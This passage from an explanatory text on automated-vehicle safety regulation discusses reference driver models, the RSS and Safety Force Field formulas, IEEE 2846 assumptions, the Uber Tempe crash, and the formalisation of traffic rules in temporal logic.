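For some situations, the regulation gives figures, including a table of minimum gaps to the vehicle in front. At 7.2 km/h, the system must stay at least 1.0 second behind, which is 2 metres. At 30 km/h, the minimum is 1.3 seconds, or 10.8 metres, and at 60 km/h it is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. The manufacturer interpolates between the listed speeds, so a car doing 45 km/h needs 1.45 seconds, or about 18 metres. If another driver cuts into the gap, the system must restore it at the next opportunity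 without braking harshly.

A second rule covers cut-ins, in which a slower car from the next lane moves in front. It uses the time to collision, which is the distance to the other car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The system must avoid a crash if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the time margin needed for braking. A car that closes on another at speed v and brakes at 6 metres per second squared uses up v²/12 metres of the gap before it matches the other car's speed. Dividing that distance by v gives v/12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect.

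At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The system must therefore avoid hitting a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but this rule does not require it to avoid one that cuts in 10 metres ahead. At 15 metres per second, the threshold is 1.6 seconds, or 24 metres. Engineers take the measurement when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car holds a steady speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

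Where the regulation gives no specific figures, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex offers guidance on what such a driver can manage, and now includes two reference driver models, which are formulas that an engineer can run in a simulated traffic conflict. If the model driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the system should avoid it too.

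The first model draws largely on Japanese research. Its driver ignores a car in the next lane until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and the braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared).

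The second model uses fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree instead of drawing a sharp line between safe and dangerous. The modelled driver predicts the paths of both cars and brakes gently, at up to 4 metres per second squared, if the paths might meet. If a crash is close, the driver can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared.

These parts of the regulation do not all describe the same driver. Suppose a car doing 60 km/h is following another at the minimum gap of 26.7 metres, and the car in front suddenly brakes at 1 g. The car in front stops after about 14 metres, so the car behind has about 41 metres to stop. The driver in the first model needs just over 42 metres and would hit the car in front at roughly 17 km/h. With a 2-second gap, which the annex uses in its example, the same driver would stop with 5 metres to spare. The minimum gap is therefore safe in this case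 only for a machine that reacts faster than the careful driver in the first model.

Another annex of the original version also uses the average driver as a benchmark. The manufacturer must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement prevents a manufacturer from offsetting a dangerous weakness in one scenario with good results in others, at least for the listed scenarios.

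### Testing the model drivers against real ones

The two models became part of a regulation before anyone had compared them with people in real emergencies. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested them on cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash. The one earlier study used recordings of everyday motorway traffic.

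The recordings came from an American project that fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. A search found 685 suitable conflicts, only three of them crashes. An earlier project had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes and kept 51. It left out, among others, events in which the driver was distracted or had steered away instead of braking, since both models can only brake. Excluding events with poor video or unclear braking left 38. For each of these, Olleja and colleagues reconstructed the other car's path by marking its position in the video by hand.

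They then removed the human driver's reaction from each event. From the moment the real driver began to slow down, the simulated car kept a constant speed until the model triggered braking. The other car always followed its original path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
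| Median start of braking, compared with the humans | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first model's three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly, because the model has a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, crosses the lane marking once it has moved 0.85 metres sideways. If it drifts at 0.5 metres per second, it is about 10 centimetres over the line when the model driver brakes, compared with 1.25 metres at 1.5 metres per second. Real drivers tend to react faster when a situation is more urgent.

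The second model had the opposite fault. In five events, it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, often because of a small sideways movement well before the lane change began. In one event, it reacted to a car two lanes away.

Three crashes out of 24 is 13%, but with so few events, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The sample also slightly favours the humans because it includes only conflicts in which they avoided a crash, although crashes were so rare in the original search that this makes little difference. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. The project found most events by looking for sudden manoeuvres such as hard braking, so it would have missed many drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently. Olleja and colleagues concluded that their sample probably represents average drivers or somewhat worse.

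If so, the raw numbers understate the case against the first model, since a careful driver should have braked earlier than these people and the model braked later. The case against the second model is weaker, because some of its early braking may be what a careful driver would do, though we can't tell from the study how much.

When deciding on an approval, an authority that relies on the first model may excuse an ADS for a crash that ordinary people avoided. The second model can make the test too strict. Suppose a car wobbles slightly in its lane and then swerves across 2 seconds later. The model driver slows down at the wobble, so it avoids a crash that even a very good human might not. To pass, a manufacturer could make its vehicle brake for every wobble, which would annoy the passengers and surprise the drivers behind. The regulation treats both models only as guidance, so an authority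 may disregard them, but it then needs another way to decide which crashes were preventable.

### Models based on surprise

The robotaxi company Waymo uses a model called NIEON (a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict) that avoids the fixed delay. According to Olleja and colleagues, the modelled driver expects other people to behave in certain ways and responds when they don't. For example, the driver expects a car to stay in its lane. A swerve across the line contradicts that expectation much faster than a drift does, so the driver responds sooner.

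Waymo tested both this model and its own ADS in simulations of real fatal crashes in Arizona, and published the results in 2022. Each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the ADS avoided 75%. The model driver is a harder benchmark than an average driver because it is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But Waymo built both the benchmark and the system, and has an interest in the result. A model of response timing also leaves out the choices that come before a conflict, such as slowing down beside parked cars.

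*Active Inference as a Unified Model of Collision Avoidance Behavior in Human Drivers* (2025), by Julian Schumann and colleagues, presents a newer model that simulates when a driver reacts, whether the driver brakes or steers, and how the manoeuvre unfolds. Its results matched earlier findings about how human drivers respond when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming vehicle crosses into their lane. This is progress, because neither model in Regulation No. 157 includes steering. But the new model describes how people typically behave, so somebody would still have to decide how much better than typical a careful driver should be.

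### The argument over the 2026 text

American manufacturers objected to the UN phrase for this reason. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that the comparison with a competent and careful driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". The UN text does not define the baseline or explain how a manufacturer would show that its system is equivalent. The Alliance argued that writing a human benchmark into law now could create confusion, because researchers are still working out how to measure one. It asked instead for measures and pass marks tied to particular scenarios.

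The trouble with two models for a single motorway manoeuvre shows that the Alliance is right about the state of the research, but its alternative would not remove the problem. A pass mark for a cut-in still needs a basis, and the obvious one is an idea of what a good driver could have avoided. Regulation No. 157 already has scenario-based figures, but the careful driver was still needed for situations they did not cover.

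Drafters of the UN guidance have moved towards giving manufacturers more freedom. On 31 May 2026, the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept of the careful driver, taking account of national differences. A more detailed proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the careful driver a general concept and a technology-neutral basis for comparison. It would let manufacturers use reference drivers, behaviour-based approaches or a combination, without presuming that any of these is better. A behaviour-based approach presumably means showing that the vehicle does what a careful driver does, such as leaving a cyclist enough room. Manufacturers who use data on human drivers would have to select, process and interpret them appropriately.

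There are good reasons to allow this freedom. A model of motorway cut-ins can't be used to judge a robotaxi among pedestrians, and if the UN had made the first model compulsory everywhere, its late braking would now be part of the legal definition of careful driving. But the freedom also makes approvals harder to compare. One manufacturer could choose a model driver that reacts slowly and classify a crash as unpreventable, while a competitor whose model reacts faster would have to prevent the same crash. Both could describe their model driver as competent and careful, and both approvals would count equally under the 1958 Agreement.

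The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made a similar objection to the EU's draft rules for fully automated vehicles, which let manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, subject to an authority's approval. ETSC wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to show that they meet it. It said the level should be higher than the one shown by recent crash data for the same area and type of service, and should rise over time. This would make approvals easier to compare, but regulators would need good data on human driving in each type of service, and for many types such data may not exist.

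As a compromise, authorities could let each manufacturer argue its case in its own way, but also require it to report how its ADS performs in a common set of scenarios against one published reference driver. A poor result would give the authority a reason to ask questions, but would not have to lead to refusal. Authorities in different countries could also compare results to see whether they were approving very different vehicles. The reference driver would first have to pass the kind of test that Olleja and colleagues carried out.

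### A duty of care for the machine

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a lawyer, would leave more of the question to the courts. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they proposed holding an automated vehicle to the duty of care that a human driver owes to other people. The manufacturer would be liable for a crash if a court found that an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human driver would have avoided or reduced the harm in the same situation.

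This is close to the British option of a driver who is not at fault, which only five respondents chose, but Koopman and Widen use it to decide who pays after a crash, not whether to approve a vehicle. One advantage is that, like the UN ban on causing collisions, it would stop a manufacturer from defending itself with its fleet's good average. Another is that an injured person would only have to show that the vehicle drove negligently. Under American product liability law, they generally have to prove that the product was defective, which for an ADS could mean paying experts to find a fault in complex software. Judges and juries can also take account of the ice cream van, which no reference model yet includes.

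Under the duty of care, a manufacturer would owe nothing for a crash that its machine could easily have avoided but no human could, so the rule gives it no reason to use the full abilities of its sensors. The rule also works only after somebody has been hurt and the case has reached a court, or a settlement that reflects what a court would decide. The Law Commissions found that few British cases about the death of a child get that far, because insurers would rather pay the low damages than argue. In England and Wales, the family of a child who died received £15,120 for bereavement in 2020, plus funeral costs. Sums like that would not make a large company redesign its software, so an authority would still need the power to suspend a vehicle's approval.

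## What the vehicle may assume other road users will do

A driver in the middle lane of a busy motorway has cars in front, behind and on both sides. If the drivers beside her both steered into her lane, she could not escape. She carries on because she assumes they will stay in their lanes, and an ADS in the same position has to assume this too. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Intel's driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, used this example to show that no vehicle can guarantee its own safety regardless of what others do. They wrote that keeping vehicles out of such positions would mean never leaving the parking lot.

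Every behavioural requirement therefore rests on assumptions about other people, whether or not its text states them. A vehicle must allow for some bad behaviour to avoid hitting people, but it will hardly move if it allows for too much. Under the approach taken by regulators and standards bodies, an ADS must be ready for any reasonably foreseeable behaviour and may assume that nobody will do anything else. The hard part is defining, in metres and seconds, which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable.

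### How far to stay behind the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The simplest one sets the gap between a car and the one ahead. It has to be long enough for a particular worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The rear car is speeding up at that moment, goes on speeding up until it responds, and then brakes. The calculation needs these quantities:

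- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ (the Greek letter rho), the rear car's response time
- a, the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking the rear car will apply once it responds
- b_max, the hardest braking the front car might apply

Before it responds, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2·b), so the rear car then needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min). The front car stops after v_f²/(2·b_max). The gap has to make up the difference:

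d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough as long as b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the cars reach the same speed, the front one slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared and b_max is 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second before it brakes. If b_min is 4, it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the gap must be 40.4 metres. Assuming a b_min of 6 instead reduces the rear car's braking distance to 36.75 metres and nearly halves the required gap, to 22.0 metres.

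The size of the gap affects everyone on the road because it limits how many cars a lane can carry. If cars are 5 metres long, a full lane moving at 72 km/h carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the longer gap and 2,670 at the shorter one. At 60 km/h, the formula gives gaps of 17.2 and 30.2 metres for the two values of b_min, and UN Regulation No. 157 requires a gap between these, 26.7 metres.

Two papers interpret b_min differently. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, which depends on the passengers. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, treat it as the least braking that the car can be relied on to achieve, which depends on the tyres, brakes and road. A regulator who wrote the formula into law would have to specify which meaning applied.

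### The other rules

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise. A driver must not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way. They must also take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

To judge a cut-in, the vehicle needs a safe sideways distance, which is calculated much like the one for following. The distance is safe if a small margin would remain after two cars drift towards each other, picking up sideways speed for the whole response time, and then both correct. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise, and cars in the same lane are always too close sideways, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Each driver must then make what the paper calls a proper response, which depends on the distance that became unsafe last. If one car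 drifts towards another alongside it, the drifting car must stop drifting and the other must not move towards it. If a car closes on the one ahead, the car behind must brake.

The front car has no duty to speed up for somebody approaching from behind, because that could conflict with its duty to brake for something ahead. In the earlier example of the ball and the motorcyclist, the motorcyclist was following too closely, so under RSS he would be responsible if the car braked hard and he ran into it. This determines who is to blame, but not which of the two people the car should put at risk.

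Right of way changes what a vehicle may assume, but it never permits the vehicle to drive into somebody. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but at a zebra crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the vehicle may approach at normal speed, assuming she will wait. If she steps out anyway, the vehicle must stop if it still can, but under RSS it is not responsible for hitting her if she stepped out too late for it to stop.

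The paper also calculates how far a pedestrian could move before stopping. It assumes that a person standing on a residential street takes half a second to respond and can speed up or slow down at 2 metres per second squared. That person could move half a metre before stopping, so vehicles must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. For somebody running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 metres, although its formula gives only about 5 metres with the same values.

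When something blocks its view, the vehicle must assume that a road user could be in any hidden spot, moving at any speed up to a limit that depends on the place. Without such a limit, nobody could pull out of a side street beside a building, because a car just out of sight might be travelling at any speed.

### If everybody complied

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claimed that no collisions would occur if all road users followed these rules. In their proof, nobody starts driving in a dangerous situation, and a situation must become dangerous before a collision can occur. When a situation becomes dangerous, the proper responses keep the road users apart until the danger has passed, and the same argument then applies again. For the lengthwise rule, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to produce a computer-checked proof that collisions cannot occur in the model.

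The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues found that if the rear car has the better brakes, the two cars can collide while braking even though their final stopping points would be well apart. For example, a robotaxi might brake at 8 metres per second squared behind a lorry that manages 4, with both starting at 20 metres per second and the other values as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the robotaxi gains 1.9 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so it needs at least that much room. An ADS that can outbrake much of the traffic will often meet this case. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to cover it.

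Other assumptions are about the people outside the vehicle, such as how hard the driver in front will brake. If the ADS keeps the 22.0-metre gap but the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, then in the worst case the ADS needs 5 metres more than it has and hits that car at about 28 km/h.

In another example from the Mobileye paper, a car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment without braking hard, and the driver behind, whose view the car had blocked, crashes into the stationary vehicle. Under RSS, the second driver may assume that the first is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead, since drivers could not otherwise follow each other as closely as they do on motorways. The first driver broke the rules but was not in the crash, and the second crashed despite following them. The paper accepts that nobody is clearly responsible.

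The theorem, then, applies only if everyone on the road follows these rules. Human drivers will not all do so, which is why Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to reduce accidents to zero. The more modest claim that a vehicle following the rules will not cause a crash still holds. This could help the drafters of the UN rules, who have banned ADS from causing collisions without settling what "cause" means. Under RSS, the road user who failed to give the proper response caused the collision, and an investigator can use recorded speeds and distances to check who that was.

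But the assumed values would then determine who is to blame. If the rule sets b_max at 8, an ADS that runs into a car braking at 9 is not responsible, even if it could easily have left more room. Hasuo thinks manufacturers would benefit from knowing where their liability ends, but the people in the other car might want a court to decide afresh who was to blame.

### IEEE 2846 and reasonably foreseeable behaviour

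IEEE standard 2846-2022, published in April 2022, lists the assumptions a maker has to consider. An overview from IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition rules out very little, because researchers have measured many kinds of rare behaviour in traffic and the definition gives no rate below which a maker may ignore them.

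The overview describes seven scenarios. The vehicle may be following another road user, passing alongside one, or driving with one in front and one behind. A pedestrian or cyclist may cross its path, or another road user may come the other way. The vehicle may also reach a junction, with either a clear or a blocked view. For each scenario and kind of road user, the standard names the quantities that need a limit. When the vehicle is following, the only one is how hard the road user in front may brake. When it passes another road user, the limits apply to that road user's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the limits apply to the pedestrian's speed and response time, and to how quickly the pedestrian can change direction.

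The standard represents each limit by a symbol and leaves the maker to choose the number. Its methods for checking a design include no pass mark for any scenario. One company could assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, another could assume 10, and both could show that they had considered the matter. According to the scope statement on the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard also does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

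According to the overview, regulators had by then put numbers on only two such assumptions. German rules let a lane-keeping system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Using that figure in the worked example would lengthen the gap from 22.0 to 27.0 metres. UN Regulation No. 157 treats the system's own braking as an emergency manoeuvre if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared.

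Later work has added more on how to choose the values than on what they should be. In April 2025, IEEE published a recommended practice, 3321-2024, on how to choose and validate values for a given setting and update them as a situation develops. In May 2026, a status report from IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, which covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. The group also planned a workshop for 30 July 2026 to take proposals for new projects.

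### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chipmaker NVIDIA published a rival to RSS in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019). NVIDIA made nearly the same promise as Mobileye: no vehicle can be safe regardless of what others do, but it can avoid contributing to an unsafe situation, and if every road user did so, there would be no collisions.

NVIDIA's method has a single principle, avoiding collisions, which the company contrasted with longer sets of rules, according to VentureBeat. Each road user has a safety procedure, such as braking in a straight line. Its claimed set is the space it would occupy at each moment of that procedure. If two claimed sets overlap, both road users could be in the same place at the same time, and each must act. To choose the action, the software calculates the safety potential, a number that measures how safe the situation is.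 NVIDIA says the software tests which changes in control would do most to prevent the collision. VentureBeat reported that the system can steer as well as brake.

Mobileye, which had a commercial interest in the claim, accused NVIDIA of copying RSS. The two models do have much in common, including their dependence on assumed values. In Safety Force Field, the claimed set for braking in a straight line is longer if the designer assumes weaker brakes, so somebody still has to decide how hard cars brake. Safety Force Field's single principle makes the software simpler to describe, but RSS is more useful after a crash because its rules determine which of the two road users should have given way.

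### A pedestrian behind a parked van

The choice of values matters most where the vehicle's view is blocked. Suppose an ADS drives past a parked van, leaving a gap of w metres between the sides of the two vehicles. A pedestrian steps out from in front of the van, and the ADS sees her as soon as she clears the corner. If she moves at u metres per second, she reaches the ADS's path w/u seconds later.

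At speed v, with response time ρ and braking rate b, the vehicle needs v·ρ + v²/(2·b) metres to stop. If she appears further ahead than that, it stops in time. If she appears closer, its front must get past her before she reaches its path, which it does if she is less than v·w/u metres ahead. Together these cover every distance as long as v·ρ + v²/(2·b) is no greater than v·w/u. Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest speed that the vehicle can safely use:

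v = 2·b·(w/u − ρ)

The table uses the same half-second response time and braking rate of 7 metres per second squared as the earlier examples. The pedestrian speeds come from a review of 30 technical documents summarised in IEEE's 2022 overview.

| Assumed speed of the pedestrian | 1 m from the van | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (average walk) | 8 km/h | 25 km/h | 42 km/h | 59 km/h |
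| 1.8 m/s (fastest walk in a laboratory) | 3 km/h | 17 km/h | 31 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 2.5 m/s (typical peak when jogging) | none | 5 km/h | 15 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s (fastest jog in a laboratory) | none | none | none | 6 km/h |

"None" means that, whatever the vehicle's speed, she could be in front of it before it starts to brake. At a crawl the vehicle would only bump her, so a sensible rule would also consider how hard it hits her. The calculation also ignores the possibility that she walks into the vehicle's side.

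A driver who passes 2 metres from the van at 42 km/h is relying on the pedestrian to walk. But the pedestrian may run, as children chasing balls do. At 4 metres per second, she reaches the vehicle's path within half a second, and it can hit her at the full 42 km/h. Still, a designer cannot use the highest speed on record. The review includes a maximum of 12.4 metres per second, about as fast as the best sprinters have ever run, and no vehicle could pass a parked van if it had to allow for that.

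Distance from the van matters as much as speed. For somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second, every extra half-metre between the vehicle and the van lets the vehicle go about 17 km/h faster. A good requirement would therefore let the vehicle either move further out or slow down.

RSS lets the vehicle assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dash into the road, so safety in this case depends entirely on the sideways speed that a regulator allows for. Koopman and colleagues point out that if vehicles treated every parked car as hiding a child about to jump out, traffic would be gridlocked day and night. They would vary the assumption with the evidence. A vehicle would assume that a child is unlikely in the middle of the night, drive more carefully with children nearby, and slow sharply if a ball rolled into the street. Careful people drive this way, but it moves much of the safety argument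 from the formula to the software that must detect such evidence.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an experimental automated driving system (ADS), which had been driving for about 19 minutes with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the vehicle was doing 45 mph (72 km/h) and that Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

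The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 113 metres away. With a half-second response and braking of 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 39 metres. But Smart Cities Dive reported that the system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when 24 metres remained.

In between, the software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explained that the software could classify something as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. It therefore switched between labelling her a vehicle or a bicycle, which it assumed would continue along the next lane, and an unknown object, which it assumed would stay still. Each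 time the label changed, the software discarded her previous movements, so it could not work out from her path that she was walking into the car's lane.

The software did not assume that people cross roads wherever it suits them. It also failed to keep track of the pedestrian's movements, which could have let it predict the collision even without recognising her as a person. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was switched off, and the NTSB documents that IEEE Spectrum described in 2019 blamed the operator, the company and the state of Arizona. Still, a written requirement to allow for pedestrians on any part of an ordinary street would have exposed the missing assumption before the vehicle left the test track.

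It is not certain that either RSS or IEEE 2846 would have done so. Under RSS, the vehicle would have had to brake for Herzberg, because she was in the road while it still had plenty of room to stop, but the rule works only once the vehicle has recognised that somebody is there. The crossing scenario in IEEE's 2022 overview places the pedestrian in or near a crosswalk, possibly crossing against the signal. The overview's list of scenarios is not meant to be exhaustive, and the 2026 amendment extends it, but a company that considered only that version of the crossing scenario could have repeated Uber's mistake.

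### Ice, faulty measurements and timid vehicles

The formulas also need information that a vehicle does not have. How hard a car can brake depends on the grip between its tyres and the road, which changes with ice, rain, slope and wear. Koopman and colleagues calculated the RSS gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). It was 1.4 metres when the rear car had excellent grip and the front car very little, and 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car was not. If cars always kept a gap safe enough for ice, they would be more than half a kilometre apart even on dry roads.

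Their answer was to divide the ODD into many small sets of conditions, each with its own limits. The mathematical proof holds within each set, but it remains uncertain whether the vehicle has correctly identified the set it is in. They admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty around. The division would be a real improvement if makers could measure how often their vehicles misjudge the road, but a vehicle is likely to miss a small patch of ice. They therefore suggest that the vehicle switch to the cautious limits in advance, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

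Sensor errors can also cause collisions. If the ADS in the car-following example measures a gap of 22 metres when the true gap is 17, it can hit the car in front at 28 km/h, the same speed as when that car brakes too hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect every object, so that one can make up for the other's errors. This helps only if both systems don't fail at the same time, as they might in thick fog. Hasuo mentions work on rules that tolerate measurement errors, which in practice tend to require longer gaps.

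When the ADS leaves a longer gap, other drivers move into it and the ADS has to fall back again. Pedestrians may also learn to take advantage of a vehicle that always gives way. Some of this caution is avoidable. Hasuo describes an extension of RSS that counts swerving, as well as braking, as a way to avoid a collision, so the vehicle can follow more closely when there is an empty lane to swerve into.

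Another objection is that nobody can prove that a driving system based on machine learning obeys any formula. Hasuo proposes leaving the complex system unproven and adding a simple monitor. The complex system drives as long as the car keeps the RSS distances. When the car is about to breach one, the monitor hands control to a second, much simpler system that carries out the proper response. This could suit the single-model systems that worry Japan, because the authority would need to examine only the simple parts. However, it protects people only in situations for which somebody has written a rule, and a great many still have none.

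### Who picks the values

Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to set the values, because they determine what every driver, human or machine, may assume about other drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) gives another reason. RSS tries to separate acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving, and that distinction depends on what a particular society accepts. A gap that seems normal in one city may seem rude or timid in another, and measuring how well cars brake cannot settle which city is right.

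Manufacturers can reply that they know their vehicles' brakes and sensors better than any regulator does, and that one fixed number would suit some roads badly. This is a good argument for letting them choose b_min, which describes their own vehicle, but a weaker one for letting them choose b_max or the assumed speed of a hidden pedestrian, because those describe other people, who bear much of the risk if the number is wrong. A regulator could publish minimum values for other people's behaviour on each type of road and leave manufacturers to justify the values for their own vehicles.

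For now, companies make most of the decisions about what a vehicle may assume. The eight voting members of the IEEE group in May 2026 were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, NVIDIA, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, and regulators attended occasionally as observers.

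## Turning traffic law into requirements a machine can be checked against

A driver with a green light assumes that drivers on the side road will stop, because the law tells them to. Traffic law was written for people and already contains many of the assumptions that road users make about each other. The UN and EU rules each incorporate all of it in a one-line clause. Under paragraph 4.1.2.6 of the draft global regulation, the ADS "shall comply with traffic rules", in line with how the relevant law applies where the vehicle is operating. The EU's rules, as the European Commission wrote them in 2022, require compliance with the traffic rules of the country of operation.

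### Why American manufacturers object

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts compliance with traffic law as a design objective but told NHTSA that it cannot work as a federal standard. State and local traffic laws differ and often call for judgement, so a federal standard, which has to be objective, cannot simply refer to them. The Alliance also argued that nobody could regulate a separate software version for every jurisdiction, given how many there are and how often their rules change.

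The point about software versions is the weakest. One program can look up the rules for the street it is on, much as a satnav looks up the speed limit, and robotaxi companies already launch one city at a time. The point about judgement is much stronger, and UN experts have partly conceded it. In their rules for driver assistance systems, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, they acknowledge that full compliance may not be achievable because traffic rules are so complex and vary so much between countries. They rely on the driver to comply where the system cannot. The UN requires an ADS to comply even though it has no such driver.

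AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, told NHTSA that state and local policy should continue to determine what is safest for each community. It wanted the regulation to cover every traffic safety law in the place where a vehicle operates, including laws the regulation does not mention. It also wanted manufacturers to update their software when the law changes and to document how the software handles regional differences. Local authorities would need a way to tell operators about school zones, road works and temporary restrictions.

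The two sides partly agree, since the Alliance also wants manufacturers to have a continuing duty to collect updated traffic rules under their safety management systems. They disagree about whether compliance should be a requirement for the vehicle itself.

Type approval puts an authority in that position, but an authority in one country may approve a vehicle that will drive under another country's law. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal on lane-keeping systems that would require manufacturers to summarise their assessment of the traffic rules for each territory where the system can be active. It would also give authorities in those territories at least 30 days' notice before approval. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations opposed compulsory advance notice but were willing to share the documents.

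Under the new UN rules, manufacturers must demonstrate compliance through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News. A simulator can run a million kilometres overnight, but before a computer can check that driving against traffic law, someone has to write the law in a form it can process.

### One motorway rule, written out

Section 4 of Germany's Road Traffic Regulation requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough back to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if it brakes suddenly. Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich turned this and other motorway rules into logic in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). They also drew on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, because the regulation alone leaves out too much detail.

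The distance rule needs an exception for when another driver cuts in, because the gap suddenly becomes too short through no fault of the vehicle behind, which needs a little time to restore it. The rule then requires a vehicle to keep a safe distance at every moment from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle cut in during the last few seconds.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what is true at different times. With three seconds for the exception, a slightly simplified version of the rule is:

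G( same_lane(e, o) ∧ ahead(o, e) ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in(o, e) → safe_distance(e, o) )

Here e is the automated vehicle and o is any other vehicle. The symbols mean:

- G ("globally"): what follows holds at every moment of the drive
- ∧: and
- ¬: not
- O[0,3] ("once"): this was true at some point in the last three seconds
- →: if everything on the left is true, the right side must be true too

A program can check this against a recording, moment by moment, once somebody has defined the four terms followed by brackets. Most of the legal judgement goes into those definitions. For example, they have to settle whether a car with one wheel over the lane marking is in the same lane. A safe distance depends on response times and braking, as in the RSS formula.

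If both vehicles are doing 108 km/h (30 metres per second) and can brake equally hard, an ADS that responds in half a second needs a gap of 15 metres, ignoring any acceleration before it responds. German drivers learn to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 54 metres here, and fines start below half that distance, 27 metres. An ADS that follows at 20 metres would therefore satisfy the formula but, if it stayed there, commit a finable offence. Whoever formalises the rule has to choose between its purpose, which an ADS with this response time can meet at 15 metres, and the distance the authorities enforce.

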